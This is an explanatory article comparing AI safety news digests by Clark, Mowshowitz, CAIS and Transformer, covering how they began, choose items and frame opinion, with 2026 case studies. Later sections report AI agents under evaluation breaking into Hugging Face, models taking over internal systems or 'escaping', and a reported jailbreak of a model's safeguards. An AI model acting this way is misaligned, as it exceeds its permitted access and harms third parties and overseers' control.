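# AI news digest newsletters for readers concerned about AI safety

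## What these newsletters are and how they began

An AI news digest is a regular newsletter that summarizes many recent developments in artificial intelligence. Several are written for readers who take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause large-scale or irreversible harm. The best known are Jack Clark's *Import AI*; the numbered weekly posts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*; the *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit; and the weekly briefing from *Transformer*, a publication about the politics of AI.

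People read these newsletters because each week brings more AI news than one person can follow. In 2024, when the journalist Shakeel Hashim opened his briefing to the public, he wrote in Transformer that keeping track of all the regulatory proposals, product launches, deals, interviews and opinion pieces was "close to impossible". Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), from 19 November, opens with new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's stock market debut, another rise in cyber incidents, and the chipmaker Nvidia's search for a new chief executive. Two weeks later, in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that he had gone back to working seven days a week and was still behind. Readers with other jobs are unlikely to keep up, and even a digest that takes up a writer's whole week leaves some news out.

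In September 2016, Clark was already pointing *Import AI* readers to two tools for navigating a "research paper deluge". Ten years later, in *Import AI 480*, he defined the "singularity" as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, and wrote that its early stages had begun. He describes his newsletter as an attempt to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people.

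| Digest | Writer | Publisher | Began | Appears | Purpose | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Import AI* | Jack Clark | Clark himself | 2016 | Weekly | Document the frontier of AI research and analyse what it may lead to | A wide public, though one at ease with technical detail |
| Numbered AI posts on *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Zvi Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz himself | February 2023 | Weekly | Round up the week in AI, from everyday uses to catastrophic risk | Anyone interested, with encouragement to skip around |
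| *AI Safety Newsletter* | Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks (late 2026) | CAIS | April 2023 | Fortnightly, at first weekly | Discuss developments in AI and AI safety | General readers with no technical background |
| *Transformer*'s weekly briefing | Shakeel Hashim, now with a staff | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Privately about 2023, publicly 2024 | Weekly | Help decision-makers anticipate and steer the effects of AI | Policymakers and others in AI policy |

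Two of these newsletters publish more than a digest. *Don't Worry About the Vase* usually has five posts a week, including one AI update, and Mowshowitz also writes there about housing, medicine, education and games. The blog's archive has a post for every weekday from April 9 to 23, 2026, and only two of those eleven posts are numbered updates. Most of the others examine a single new model or podcast at length. *Transformer* publishes reported features and opinion pieces alongside its briefing. People who recommend "Zvi" or "Transformer" as a way to keep up may mean just the digest or the whole publication, which is much more to read.

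### Digests of research, 2016 to 2022

*Import AI* is the oldest of the four by more than six years. Its eighth issue (Clark, 2016) is dated 19 September 2016, so if the early issues came out weekly, the first appeared at the start of August. Clark had reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg. In issue 4 he told readers that he was joining OpenAI, then a young research organisation, and would continue the newsletter in his spare time. He later co-founded Anthropic. The first issue was a page of short notes on topics such as image-generating networks, bias in language data and the power consumption of Google's data centres. It mentioned safety only in a wry line about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligent machines. By late 2026 Clark had reached *Import AI 482*, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks.

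On 9 April 2018, Rohin Shah sent out the first *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest specifically about safety research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised recent papers and forum posts for other researchers and added his opinions. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the project had by then grown to eight active summarisers and had a formal application process, and summarisers could choose to be paid.

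Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) records that he had taken on six more contributors, but that over half of the team no longer wrote summaries and he was again producing most of the content. He was content with this because he had changed the newsletter's purpose. Many of his early summaries were what he called advertisements, which stated a problem and a result so that a researcher could decide whether to read the paper. He had since moved towards explanations, which give the key idea so that the researcher does not need to read the paper. Explanations take more room, so he covered fewer papers, and he chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers that this had made the newsletter a poorer overview of the field, though he still thought it a pretty good one. The latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*,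 the audio edition, covers issue 173 and dates from July 2022.

Dan Hendrycks, who now co-writes AISN, started the *ML Safety Newsletter* around 2021 for a different set of specialists. (ML is machine learning, the family of techniques behind modern AI.) In *MLSN #1*, he promised a monthly issue on empirical safety research that the wider machine-learning community would find "palatable". He began with papers submitted to ICLR, one of that community's main conferences. One paper introduced a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, did 17% worse on the test than one with 0.125 billion, which suggested that building bigger models would not by itself make them more truthful. By *MLSN #8*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was publishing the newsletter.

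In October 2022 Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety research events, reviewed the existing newsletters. Its announcement, *Newsletter for Alignment Research* (2022), praised them as deep examinations of theory but found that none covered "up-to-date, weekly events". Apart proposed to fill that gap. The events in its own issue of 20 October are nearly all researchers' writings: Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case that AI threatens human existence, a reply to her, an essay predicting human-level AI within 20 years, and a survey in *Nature*. The issue then lists fellowships and grants to apply for, but it covers no product launches or laws.

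### Digests of news, from 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT about six weeks later. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot code-named Sydney to its search engine, Bing, and Sydney threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Mowshowitz had so many browser tabs open on the story that he wrote a roundup, *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023). He said at the start that he would leave out most things that had not come to light in the past week, nearly everything technical, and speculation about future paths to human-level AI. He called himself an amateur and said he wanted people to be able to follow without knowing the forum he came from. The roundup consisted of screenshots from users, press coverage, Microsoft's response and other people's theories of what had gone wrong. The post of 3 December 2026 was the 197th, an average of almost exactly one a week.

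The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started the *AI Safety Newsletter* that April. *AI Safety Newsletter #1* opens by saying that recent advances had put AI at the centre of attention, then covers opinion polls about human extinction, OpenAI's decision to connect ChatGPT to the internet, and a paper on which jobs language models might affect. It says readers need no technical background and refers those who want technical research to the *ML Safety Newsletter*. CAIS therefore ran both a research digest and a news digest, for different readers, and it still recommends the older research digest "for highly technical safety news". The lead stories on the *AI Safety Newsletter* page for the second half of 2026 concern elections, a White House accord with AI companies, talks between the United States and China, cyberattacks and model releases.

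*Transformer* began as a private weekly summary that Hashim, a former *Economist* journalist, sent for a year to several hundred people who worked on AI in government, universities and nonprofits. He opened it to everyone in 2024. About a year later, he announced in *Welcome to Transformer 2.0* that the mostly one-person weekly was becoming a newsroom with reporters and editors. The briefing continued after the change.

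After ChatGPT, new newsletters took on the job of summarizing AI news, rather than the old research digests. The timing and opening lines of *AI #1* and AISN #1 leave little doubt that ChatGPT prompted them. Shah's digest had already stopped by then, Hendrycks's kept to papers, and *Import AI* still builds most of its items around a piece of research. Issue 480, for example, covers a proof in quantum computing, a sensor glove from Meta, and a method for training one model on two continents, and describes the last in terms a newcomer would have to look up.

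Covering news was also harder in some ways than summarising research. A story like Sydney's has to be pieced together from screenshots, rumours and company statements within days, before interest fades, while a research paper sets out its methods and can wait a month for a summary. Shah wrote for researchers who could open the paper and catch his mistakes. Most readers of a news digest have neither the time nor the training to check it, so they depend much more on the editor's judgement.

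### Ideas, communities and companies

Much of this writing assumes that readers know the term "existential risk", which means a threat of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. A survey of AI researchers that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) #1 described the second part as "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include a future where people survive but machines make the decisions. The idea reached a wide public in 2023 through a one-sentence CAIS statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed it, as AISN #9 reported the following week.

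Transformative AI is a broader term for AI powerful enough to reshape society radically, for good or ill. It covers any system with that effect, however the system works and whether or not it resembles a human mind. *Transformer* says on its About page only that there is a "non-negligible chance" of such technology and a chance that it would bring society-wide risks. It does not claim to know how likely either is, or when either might happen. A safety-minded reader, in the sense used here, need not believe more than that. Mowshowitz is far more alarmed, but he also gives much of each post to what he calls mundane utility, the ordinary usefulness of today's models, and encourages people to read whichever parts they value.

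Many of the writers and readers come from two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well, where people were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before today's chatbots existed. LessWrong has a more selective sister site for research, the Alignment Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many have concluded that reducing risk from AI is one of the best ways to do it. They have the EA Forum, where posts on AI tend to be about priorities, organisations and forecasts.

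Several of these newsletters have ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. LessWrong republishes Mowshowitz's posts, Shah put his retrospective on the Alignment Forum, CAIS has posted its newsletters on the EA Forum, and Hashim used to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Clark came through journalism and then AI companies instead. A shared background gives these writers a common vocabulary and early word of new research, but it also limits what they hear about without looking for it. Apart Research warned in 2022 that a lot of relevant work, such as research on cybersecurity and AI legislation, did not appear in rationalist and effective altruist channels at all.

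The digests mostly cover a small group of companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also develop large models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Nvidia designs most of the chips the industry uses to train and run its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI appear most often, both for the products they sell and for their warnings about where the technology is heading. An Anthropic co-founder writes one of the four digests.

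Editors of these digests have to choose what goes into each issue, decide how to present it and at what length, and check it in the little time the deadline allows. They may now use AI tools to help. From issue to issue, they also have to find out who their readers are, handle their own stake in the companies and causes in the news, and test whether their selection leans to one side.

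## Choosing what goes into an issue

Before writing a digest, an editor decides where to look for news, which developments to include and how much room to give each. The four newsletters' writers have described some of these decisions, and a reader can infer others from what they publish.

### Where items come from

Hashim and his staff start from the press. In April 2025 Transformer advertised for a reporter who would write most of the weekly briefing and aim to read, or at least skim, every piece of AI news each week. Hashim already had this ambition when he ran the newsletter alone. In late 2024 he told Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, that media organisations' newsletters mostly covered their own articles, and that others kept to one area such as funding deals or policy. He wanted a single place where a reader could get everything.

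A digest built this way depends on what reporters have chosen to cover. Hashim told Filan that AI reporters had far more stories than time, and that most journalists doubted that AI could ever do nearly everything a person can do. He also mentioned arguments that specialists know well but nobody has written up briefly, such as the case for regulating AI models by the computing power used to train them. He writes separate articles about these arguments because he would not find them by skimming the news.

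Mowshowitz finds much of his material on X. In *AI #172*, his weekly post of 11 June 2026, he quotes dozens of posts by researchers, policy analysts and company staff. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" each appear under at least four headings. Mowshowitz is selective about whom he follows. When shown a list of accounts that post about Claude, he agreed that it was good but said his own list differed because he has to avoid false positives, especially those that cause him distress. Following these accounts brings him news and expert objections within hours, but much of it comes from people who read one another.

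Clark starts from research when choosing items for *Import AI*. He tells readers that it "runs on arXiv, cappuccinos, and feedback from readers". ArXiv is a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them. *Import AI 460* and *Import AI 461*, the issues of 8 and 15 June 2026, contain nine items in total. University researchers led the work behind five, and the other four come from Anthropic, the phone maker Xiaomi, the coding company Cognition and a new nonprofit called Sequent.

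The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) draws on government announcements, company posts, newspaper reports and its own work. In its *AISN #75* (2026), three of the twelve short items point to articles in *AI Frontiers*, a commentary site that CAIS publishes. Two weeks earlier, in *AISN #74*, Hiscott (2026) gave one of the main stories to a CAIS paper on the risk that adversaries could turn an organisation's AI systems against it. In issue 460, Clark likewise reported findings that he had spent months compiling at Anthropic. Editors hear about their own work first and understand it best, but each item about it takes a place that outside work could have had.

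### What gets an item in

Mowshowitz sorts the week's news under recurring headings. *AI #172* has 32 of them in its table of contents, nearly all with a line describing the section. To be included, an item mostly has to be new and fit a heading, and it can be minor. The post mentions that Google cut the price of one subscription from $8 to $5 a month and that the note-taking company Notion lost access to Claude for about 12 hours. The headings change slowly. In this issue, "Cooperative Alignment" replaced "Messages From Janusworld", and "New Draft Bill Who Dis" evidently exists because of one bill.

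Clark sets a higher bar for the four or five papers and announcements in each issue of *Import AI*. He includes a passage headed "Why this matters" in all thirteen items in issues 460, 461 and 482, so he has to find some significance in a paper beyond its own result. One item in issue 461 covers ChinaHeritaQA, a set of 2,279 photographs of 51 Chinese heritage sites with questions about them. On its own, the dataset would be a minor curiosity, but Clark could imagine the Chinese government requiring chatbots to pass a test of cultural knowledge before release.

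Seven of those thirteen items introduce a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) or a new dataset. Clark has said he likes them because hard tests are among the best ways to judge how fast AI is improving. Benchmark papers are easy to report because they come with scores and a ranking of models, but an editor who favours them will pass over work that argues or explains without measuring anything.

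*Transformer* includes minor news in one-line items about as readily as Mowshowitz does. Its 19 June 2026 briefing, *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, mentions the shoe company Allbirds, which had moved into AI and renamed itself Smartbird. Choosing the lead stories takes more judgement. According to the 2025 advert, the reporter should be able to pick out the week's big stories and explain why they matter, and applicants had to submit a 500-word sample that could serve as a lead item.

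CAIS has room for the fewest stories. The titles and subtitles of its twelve issues from June to November each name one to three subjects (Center for AI Safety, 2026). With two weeks between issues, its writers can wait until some of an event's consequences are known before covering it. They also need stories that a reader with no technical training can follow, which favours decisions by governments and companies over experiments. When research is a main story, non-specialists can usually see why it matters. For example, Hiscott chose an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, which a leading mathematician had called the first clear example of AI solving a really well-known problem.

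### What keeps an item out

On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says he avoids heavily political topics unless he can "pull the rope sideways", meaning argue for a change that neither camp is fighting over. He thinks that covering them otherwise would bring "more heat than light". He still writes about the politics of AI. In *AI #172* he attacks proposals from President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders for the government to take shares in AI companies, and he comments on a bill, a governor and a Senate candidate.

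He has also said that he leaves some subjects to other people because he has no time to look into them, and others because his comments would get in the way of productive discussion of something else. He thinks a writer should make enemies only on purpose. This is sensible advice for someone who wants people in Washington and the AI companies to listen to him, but it means readers can't tell whether he dropped a topic to protect his standing or because nothing happened that week.

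On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz gives two smaller rules. If a story's sourcing seems weak enough, he tells readers so or holds the story back. If people ask him to keep their names out of his writing, he tries to, unless they are too involved in the events.

In a busy week, lack of time largely determines what goes into an issue. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #172* that he would not read it in full unless it advanced substantially. He was inclined to think that the part about the most powerful models would do more harm than good as drafted, and he guessed that the rest was modestly good without looking into the details. In the same post he put off an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had not yet read. He limited his attention to the bill because its prospects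 were poor. A digest that works this way will be well prepared for bills that are likely to pass but late to cover any that revive unexpectedly.

Mowshowitz sometimes moves the most important subject out of the weekly post because it is too big, so someone who reads only the numbered posts misses the full coverage. In the summer of 2025 he moved nearly all of the week's policy news from *AI #127* to a post for the next day, keeping only the highlights. In April 2026 he gave two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, three separate posts each.

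The other three depend less on stated rules. CAIS sends technical research to its other newsletter. Clark writes several paragraphs about each item, so he has to leave out many papers he might have picked. *Transformer*'s staff can fit nearly anything into a line, so the news they omit is mostly news they never saw.

### Order and space

Mowshowitz's headings run from everyday usefulness to existential risk. *AI #172* opens with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", passes through new products, jobs, money and regulation before reaching "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" at number 28, and ends with jokes. This order puts the most approachable material first, but a reader who stops halfway will have read about prices and share sales and missed the subject Mowshowitz considers most important. He compensates by bolding what he thinks is unusually important in the table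 of contents, and by varying how much space each item gets. The first heading in *AI #172* has two brief notes, on made-to-order short books and on farming, while heading 18 has more than a thousand words on an essay in which Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors.

The order of items in *Transformer* suits readers who may stop partway through. The briefing of 19 June begins with three bullet points under "Need to know", followed by a lead article by Hashim and a second story by a staff reporter. Then come links to *Transformer*'s own articles, quotations from the week's arguments, and lists of short items on policy, lobbying, companies and new jobs. Research is the tenth of twelve sections, which fits Hashim's remark to Filan that he spent less time on the technical side of AI than on policy.

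Giving most items the same length makes it harder to tell which ones matter. The newsletter Transformer reported a study in which AI models beat elite human debaters roughly 275 to nil, even though the debaters had received coaching and time to prepare. Safety researchers have long worried about superhuman persuasion, but the study got only two sentences and an old quotation from OpenAI's Sam Altman, in the same research list as an item about running a Google model on a satellite.

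Clark gives more space to papers in which he finds more detail. In issue 460 he spends about a dozen paragraphs on drones that beat a Swiss racing champion, even including the aircraft's weight, and three on Anthropic's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, though he says that such self-improvement might be the most important technical trend in the world. He also ends each issue with a short piece of his own science fiction. CAIS's use of space is easier to interpret. Its newsletter gives two or three stories several paragraphs each, then covers everything else in a sentence or two under headings for government, industry and civil society.

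### One fortnight in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Center for AI Safety explained that Fable's abilities were close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too good at finding software flaws for general release. So Anthropic gave Fable strict safeguards. Amazon researchers then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards.

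On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government placed Fable under export controls and barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it shut Fable off for everyone. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the model had returned by 2 July.

The table below compares five issues from the fortnight of 8 to 21 June. Mowshowitz's next weekly post and *Transformer*'s previous briefing are not included, so the last column lists only what is missing from the other four issues.

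| Issue | Led with | Also carried | Missing from the other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, *Import AI 460*, 8 June | A test of whether AI can find loopholes in laws and rules | Anthropic's evidence that AI is speeding up its research | Racing drones; the effect of state media on what chatbots write about governments |
| *AI #172*, 11 June | A note on Fable's release that put off full coverage, then everyday uses of AI | Anthropic's essay on AI that builds AI; the draft bill; Sequent; an order to government testers to stop publishing results | A German ruling against Google; a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that Claude found; the retirement of old models |
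| Clark, *Import AI 461*, 15 June | Sequent, the new alignment nonprofit | Fable's score on a coding test, in a parenthesis | The Chinese heritage test; Xiaomi's very fast model; a test of AI as a research intern |
| Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*, 17 June | The government's restriction of Fable | Anthropic's essay; the draft bill; the order to government testers; SpaceX's stock market debut | The reported use of Mythos in cyberattacks by the National Security Agency; a letter on screening synthetic DNA; a vaccine that researchers designed with AI |
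| Transformer, 19 June | What the restriction of Fable might lead governments to do | Opposition to the draft bill; SpaceX's shares; DeepSeek's new funding | AI at the G7 summit; state laws on data centres; the persuasion study; a survey of American attitudes to AI |

Fable's release is the only event that all four newsletters mention, and they cover it very differently, partly because of when they were published. The weekly post *AI #172* reported on 11 June that Fable was out and extremely strong, but it could not cover the government's order, which came the next day. Its readers had to open a separate post on 13 June to learn about the shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026) began that post, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by remarking that no good policy gets announced after 5pm on a Friday.

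Issue 461 came out three days after the order, but Clark left the order out. He seems to have written at least part of the issue before Fable appeared. In an item about FrontierCode, Cognition's new test of coding quality, he reported a top score of 13.4% on the hardest tasks and predicted that models would pass 70% by June 2027. He then added in brackets that Fable's score of about 30% had come out shortly after he wrote this. An editor who prepares items days ahead has time to read papers properly but will miss some of the weekend's news. The subject probably mattered too, since the order was a legal and political event and *Import AI* covers research.

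The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and *Transformer* both led with the order but chose different details. CAIS reported that researchers had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic disagreed with the government's decision. It also gave background from the previous two weeks, including an executive order on testing new models. *Transformer*, two days later, gave more detail about what happened behind the scenes. The government had reportedly given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, and the White House was already annoyed that a South Korean company had access to Mythos.

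*Transformer* also reported that an independent security expert thought Amazon's findings were not serious, and Hashim wrote that nobody yet knew whether they amounted to a jailbreak. CAIS included Anthropic's defence but not the outside expert's view. Some of these details may not have been public by 17 June. Even so, someone who read only CAIS's account could easily think the danger was well established, when *Transformer*'s account gave reason to wait before judging.

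Apart from Fable, the newsletters overlap less than one might expect given their shared audience. Three of them covered Anthropic's essay. Only Clark and Mowshowitz mentioned Sequent, an organisation that hoped to raise $100–150 million for research on aligning superintelligent systems. Clark made it the top story, while Mowshowitz placed it thirteenth, under "Get Involved", because Sequent was hiring.

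### What each procedure tends to miss

**Slow developments.** All four editors choose from what has just happened, so they cover a gradual change only when a specific event, most often a new study, gives them an occasion. Clark could write about the slow build-up of state propaganda in the text that language models learn from because researchers had measured it in a *Nature* paper. They found that documents overlapping with Chinese state media made up 1.64% of the Chinese section of a widely used training dataset, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia.

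Standing headings help editors keep track of slow trends. Mowshowitz covers employment every week under "They Took Our Jobs", whether or not there is a headline. In *AI #172* he used it to say that most job losses from AI so far take the form of people not being hired, which companies don't announce. An editor who worries about missing a slow trend could give it a standing heading, and would then have to look for news about it for each issue. CAIS refers back to earlier coverage instead. Hiscott set the new result in geometry beside AISN's February report on AI solutions to more obscure problems, which let readers see how far the field had moved in four months. *Transformer*'s one-line items help least, because they cover a trend in single sentences spread over several weeks, and readers have to connect them.

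None of the five issues names a news outlet that publishes only in a language other than English. Mowshowitz learned through Techmeme, an American site that collects technology headlines, that a German court had held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries. Clark covers more foreign work than the others. Three of the five items in issue 461 involve researchers or companies in China, but all the material he quotes is in English. His readers therefore learn a lot about Chinese laboratories that want an international audience, but almost nothing about Chinese arguments over regulation, jobs or safety. *Transformer* reported several stories about Chinese companies on 19 June, mostly on investment, sales and American trade controls.

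*Import AI* has the best coverage of research from outside the large companies, including university papers. It is the only one of these newsletters where a good paper by people with few followers has a fair chance of being covered. Transformer covers more outside research than its reputation as a policy newsletter would suggest. Its seven research items include work by Oxford, the think tank RAND, a group of German medical researchers and the Pew Research Center, though each gets only a sentence or two. Both main stories in *AISN #75* are about Anthropic. Mowshowitz covers academic work mainly when someone he follows is discussing it, as with a new test of AI agents that the computer scientist Dawn Song announced on X.

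Digests cover harms already occurring more often than a critic of the safety movement might expect, but usually by reporting how institutions respond. *Transformer*'s second story on 19 June was about a package of bills on child safety and deepfakes, and a later line reported that state attorneys general had demanded documents from OpenAI about its effects on minors and old people. The coverage included almost nothing about what had happened to the people affected.

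The German case in *AI #172* is an exception, since Google's summaries had falsely linked two named publishers to shady business practices. Mowshowitz commented mostly on how the ruling might affect AI search in Germany. The main stories in AISN #75 cover what Fable could enable and what self-improving AI might lead to, and the short items include little about injuries to particular people. Clark's items for the fortnight mostly cover measurements of AI abilities. He is interested in a drone that can outfly a champion chiefly because it may later be used in wars.

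The gaps follow from how the editors work, but five issues from one unusual fortnight cannot show how often each newsletter leaves these things out or whether the omissions favour a side. Someone who read both *Import AI* and *Transformer* would have seen the university research and the government's order but missed the two German publishers.

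## Presenting the news: summary, quotation and opinion

After choosing an item, an editor decides what to put in the newsletter's own words, whom to quote and whether to add an opinion. These decisions make up most of an item's framing, so two equally accurate reports can leave readers with different ideas of who was at fault. All four newsletters mix reporting with comment, but they differ in how easily readers can tell the two apart.

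### How each newsletter builds an item

Mowshowitz builds many of his items from other people's posts. He gives the speaker's name, often with an employer in brackets, then the quotation, then his reply. Sometimes he quotes several people before replying to any of them. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), a post on a break-in by models under test, opens with two sentences of his own, then quotes OpenAI's chief executive, two other OpenAI employees and Clark. After these quotations, he gives his main conclusion, that better safeguards will not be enough unless companies also change how they train their models.

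This method shows readers the evidence. Later in the post he criticises OpenAI's public statement for its lack of alarm, but only after quoting long passages from it, so a reader who finds the statement sensibly calm can disagree with him. Readers still depend on him to trim the quotations fairly.

The chains take some practice to read. Mowshowitz quotes one person who lists three points from OpenAI's account and then adds that, luckily, models never reason about whether anyone is watching them. The addition is sarcastic, but Mowshowitz introduces the whole list as a summary of what happened. He also refers throughout to "Galaxy", a name he made up for an unreleased OpenAI system. He explains the name near the top, but he encourages readers to skip around, and those who do may miss it. A plain-language account for "civilians" comes well after the technical one.

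In short items, he often marks where his own view starts. In *AI #162* (2026), he reported a paper's interpretation of people's use of AI at home, then began his own with "I would say". In longer posts, he tends to report events and give his opinion of them in the same sentence, as when he wrote that OpenAI "made the virtuous decision" to take a misbehaving model offline.

Each item in Clark's *Import AI* has a headline, a teasing line beneath it, a summary under short labels such as "What they did" and "Results", a passage on why the work matters, and a link to the source. He quotes heavily from the paper in the summary, so readers who want only the findings can usually stop at "Why this matters".

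The labels are not completely reliable. In issue 480, Clark summarised a 2016 NASA paper's forecast that machines would match a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. Within the summary, he added without a source that AI is already around monkey level by most measures and approaching human level. In the same issue, he covered a startup that had trained one model across two continents. The "Why this matters" passage, where a reader would expect Clark's assessment, consists entirely of the startup's promotional quotations. He is more careful with some of his guesses. In issue 482, writing about a new set of drone images, he suspected that armies already had far better data from Ukraine and added that he was "speculating wildly".

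Clark's closing fiction appears under the heading "Tech Tales". The story in issue 482 is a memoir from 2033, when machines are not allowed to use an invention until people can explain it. Experts learn how the inventions work by walking through vast buildings designed to teach them, and the narrator begins to suspect the buildings are also training them to think like machines. Afterwards he lists what inspired the story, including this year's flood of mathematics papers written by AI, which people may take far longer to understand than the machines took to produce. Readers are unlikely to mistake the story for news, and fiction suits a worry for which there is no evidence yet. However, the list of inspirations also includes "the singularity which has already begun", as if that were settled.

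*Transformer* has its writers sign their arguments, which separates these pieces from the rest of the briefing. In the lead piece of *A secret AI framework won't work* (2026), an issue from early August, Hashim attacks the White House for refusing to publish its rules for testing AI models. He credits the known details to the news site Axios, quotes a critic of AI regulation and a safety advocate who both object to the secrecy, and writes that both are right. He then calls on the White House to publish the rules and on Congress to take over. Nobody in the piece defends the White House, but readers can tell from the headline and signature that it is one writer's argument.

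The unsigned lines that fill the rest of the briefing are mostly plain news, and *Transformer* adds "reportedly" to many of them, but small words can still convey opinion. *Transformer* reports in one line that OpenAI had discovered agents taking over some of its internal systems weeks before a more serious attack. It adds in the next that the company "kept training and evaluating the models anyway", where "anyway" implies criticism.

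*Transformer* prints quotations in a section called "The Discourse", each with a line of introduction and no reply. In that August issue, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that a model's "escape" from OpenAI should scare everyone. Directly below, a *Washington Post* editorial objected to the word and preferred "lab leak", because "escape" suggests an actor that schemed to get out, while "leak" puts the responsibility on the people who failed to prevent it. *Transformer* was less neutral further down, where it quoted Sam Altman's suggestion that ChatGPT could make a daily podcast for the school run and replied in one line that parents might talk to their children.

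The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) writes for people who are new to the subject. The lead story in its *AISN #78* (2026) explains what Hugging Face is in the sentence that first mentions it. Most paragraphs open with a short statement of the main point, and someone who read only those statements could follow the story. But facts, interpretations and predictions all take the same form. One paragraph opens with "Anthropic found that its models have escaped too", which reports a company's disclosure. The main clause of another paragraph's opening sentence is "capabilities will outrun attempts to improve model security", which is a forecast. A newcomer has no label or change of tone to help distinguish the two.

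The short items at the end of AISN are easier to trust. When the research group SecureBio assessed the risk of an Anthropic model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, CAIS quoted the group's ratings, including "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It also quoted Mark Zuckerberg's argument for optimism about AI without adding a rebuttal.

### The argument over open opinion

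When Hashim opened Transformer to the public in 2024, he described it as "unashamedly opinionated", like *The Economist*. He said he did not believe in hiding his opinions in pursuit of "objectivity", because he trusted readers to make up their own minds. He thought AI was a very big deal, that governments needed to regulate it and that the people with power over it needed more scrutiny. In the same post, he disclosed his ties to funders and advocacy groups, and promised to aim for complete accuracy and correct his mistakes.

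A digest's editor can reasonably state his opinions. In picking thirty items from several hundred, he has already judged what matters, and readers can allow for his views more easily if they know them.

Mowshowitz has another objection to neutral reporting. In July he reviewed the press coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face and found that most articles had the details right but "missed the importance". He wrote that Axios and *Fortune* had given the basic facts without much "heft". He thought OpenAI's own statement had the same fault, since it presented the break-in almost entirely as a security problem to fix. If he is right, a calm tone is not neutral either, because it implies that nothing extraordinary has happened.

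News agencies sell the same report to newspapers of every political leaning, so their reporters keep their own views out and attribute each disputed claim to someone. Specialist news sites often do the same. The cybersecurity site The Record headlined its report of the break-in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), which attributes the claim to the companies. Its reporter also noted that nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

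A reader who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated can use a report like this without first working out how far to trust the reporter. Attribution also shows where the evidence ends, which a confident comment can hide. The rule allows some interpretation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) opens with OpenAI's announcement, then gives its significance in a separate sentence labelled "Why it matters", much as Clark does.

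*Transformer*'s official position has narrowed since it became a newsroom. Its current statement of views commits it only to taking transformative AI and its risks seriously, and no longer includes Hashim's old belief in regulation. The statement calls "deep uncertainty" the only correct response to the current state of AI and encourages staff, who "do not agree on everything", to share their own views. A narrower position makes sense for a publication with several writers, but readers who rely on the statement alone would underestimate how firm a line the editor takes in his own articles.

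Individuals' opinions need clear labels, and *Transformer* applies them unevenly. On its home page in December 2025, it labelled articles by outside contributors "Opinion" but not its own weekly briefings, including one headlined "We're in the dumbest timeline". An April 2026 briefing has an equally blunt headline, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, but in the bullet points below it *Transformer* follows agency practice, writing that the Chinese company DeepSeek "says" its new model is three to six months behind the leaders.

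For safety-minded readers, the case for open opinion is stronger, as long as they can get the facts without first accepting the opinion. Hashim's promise of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reader who disagrees with him can separate the facts from his argument. An editor also needs to attribute claims with some of the agencies' care to make that possible.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Mowshowitz wrote his post within days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. CAIS led with the story on 4 August, after Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (2026), an analysis Hashim wrote that week, covers the break-in and several later disclosures.

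| | Mowshowitz | Center for AI Safety | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
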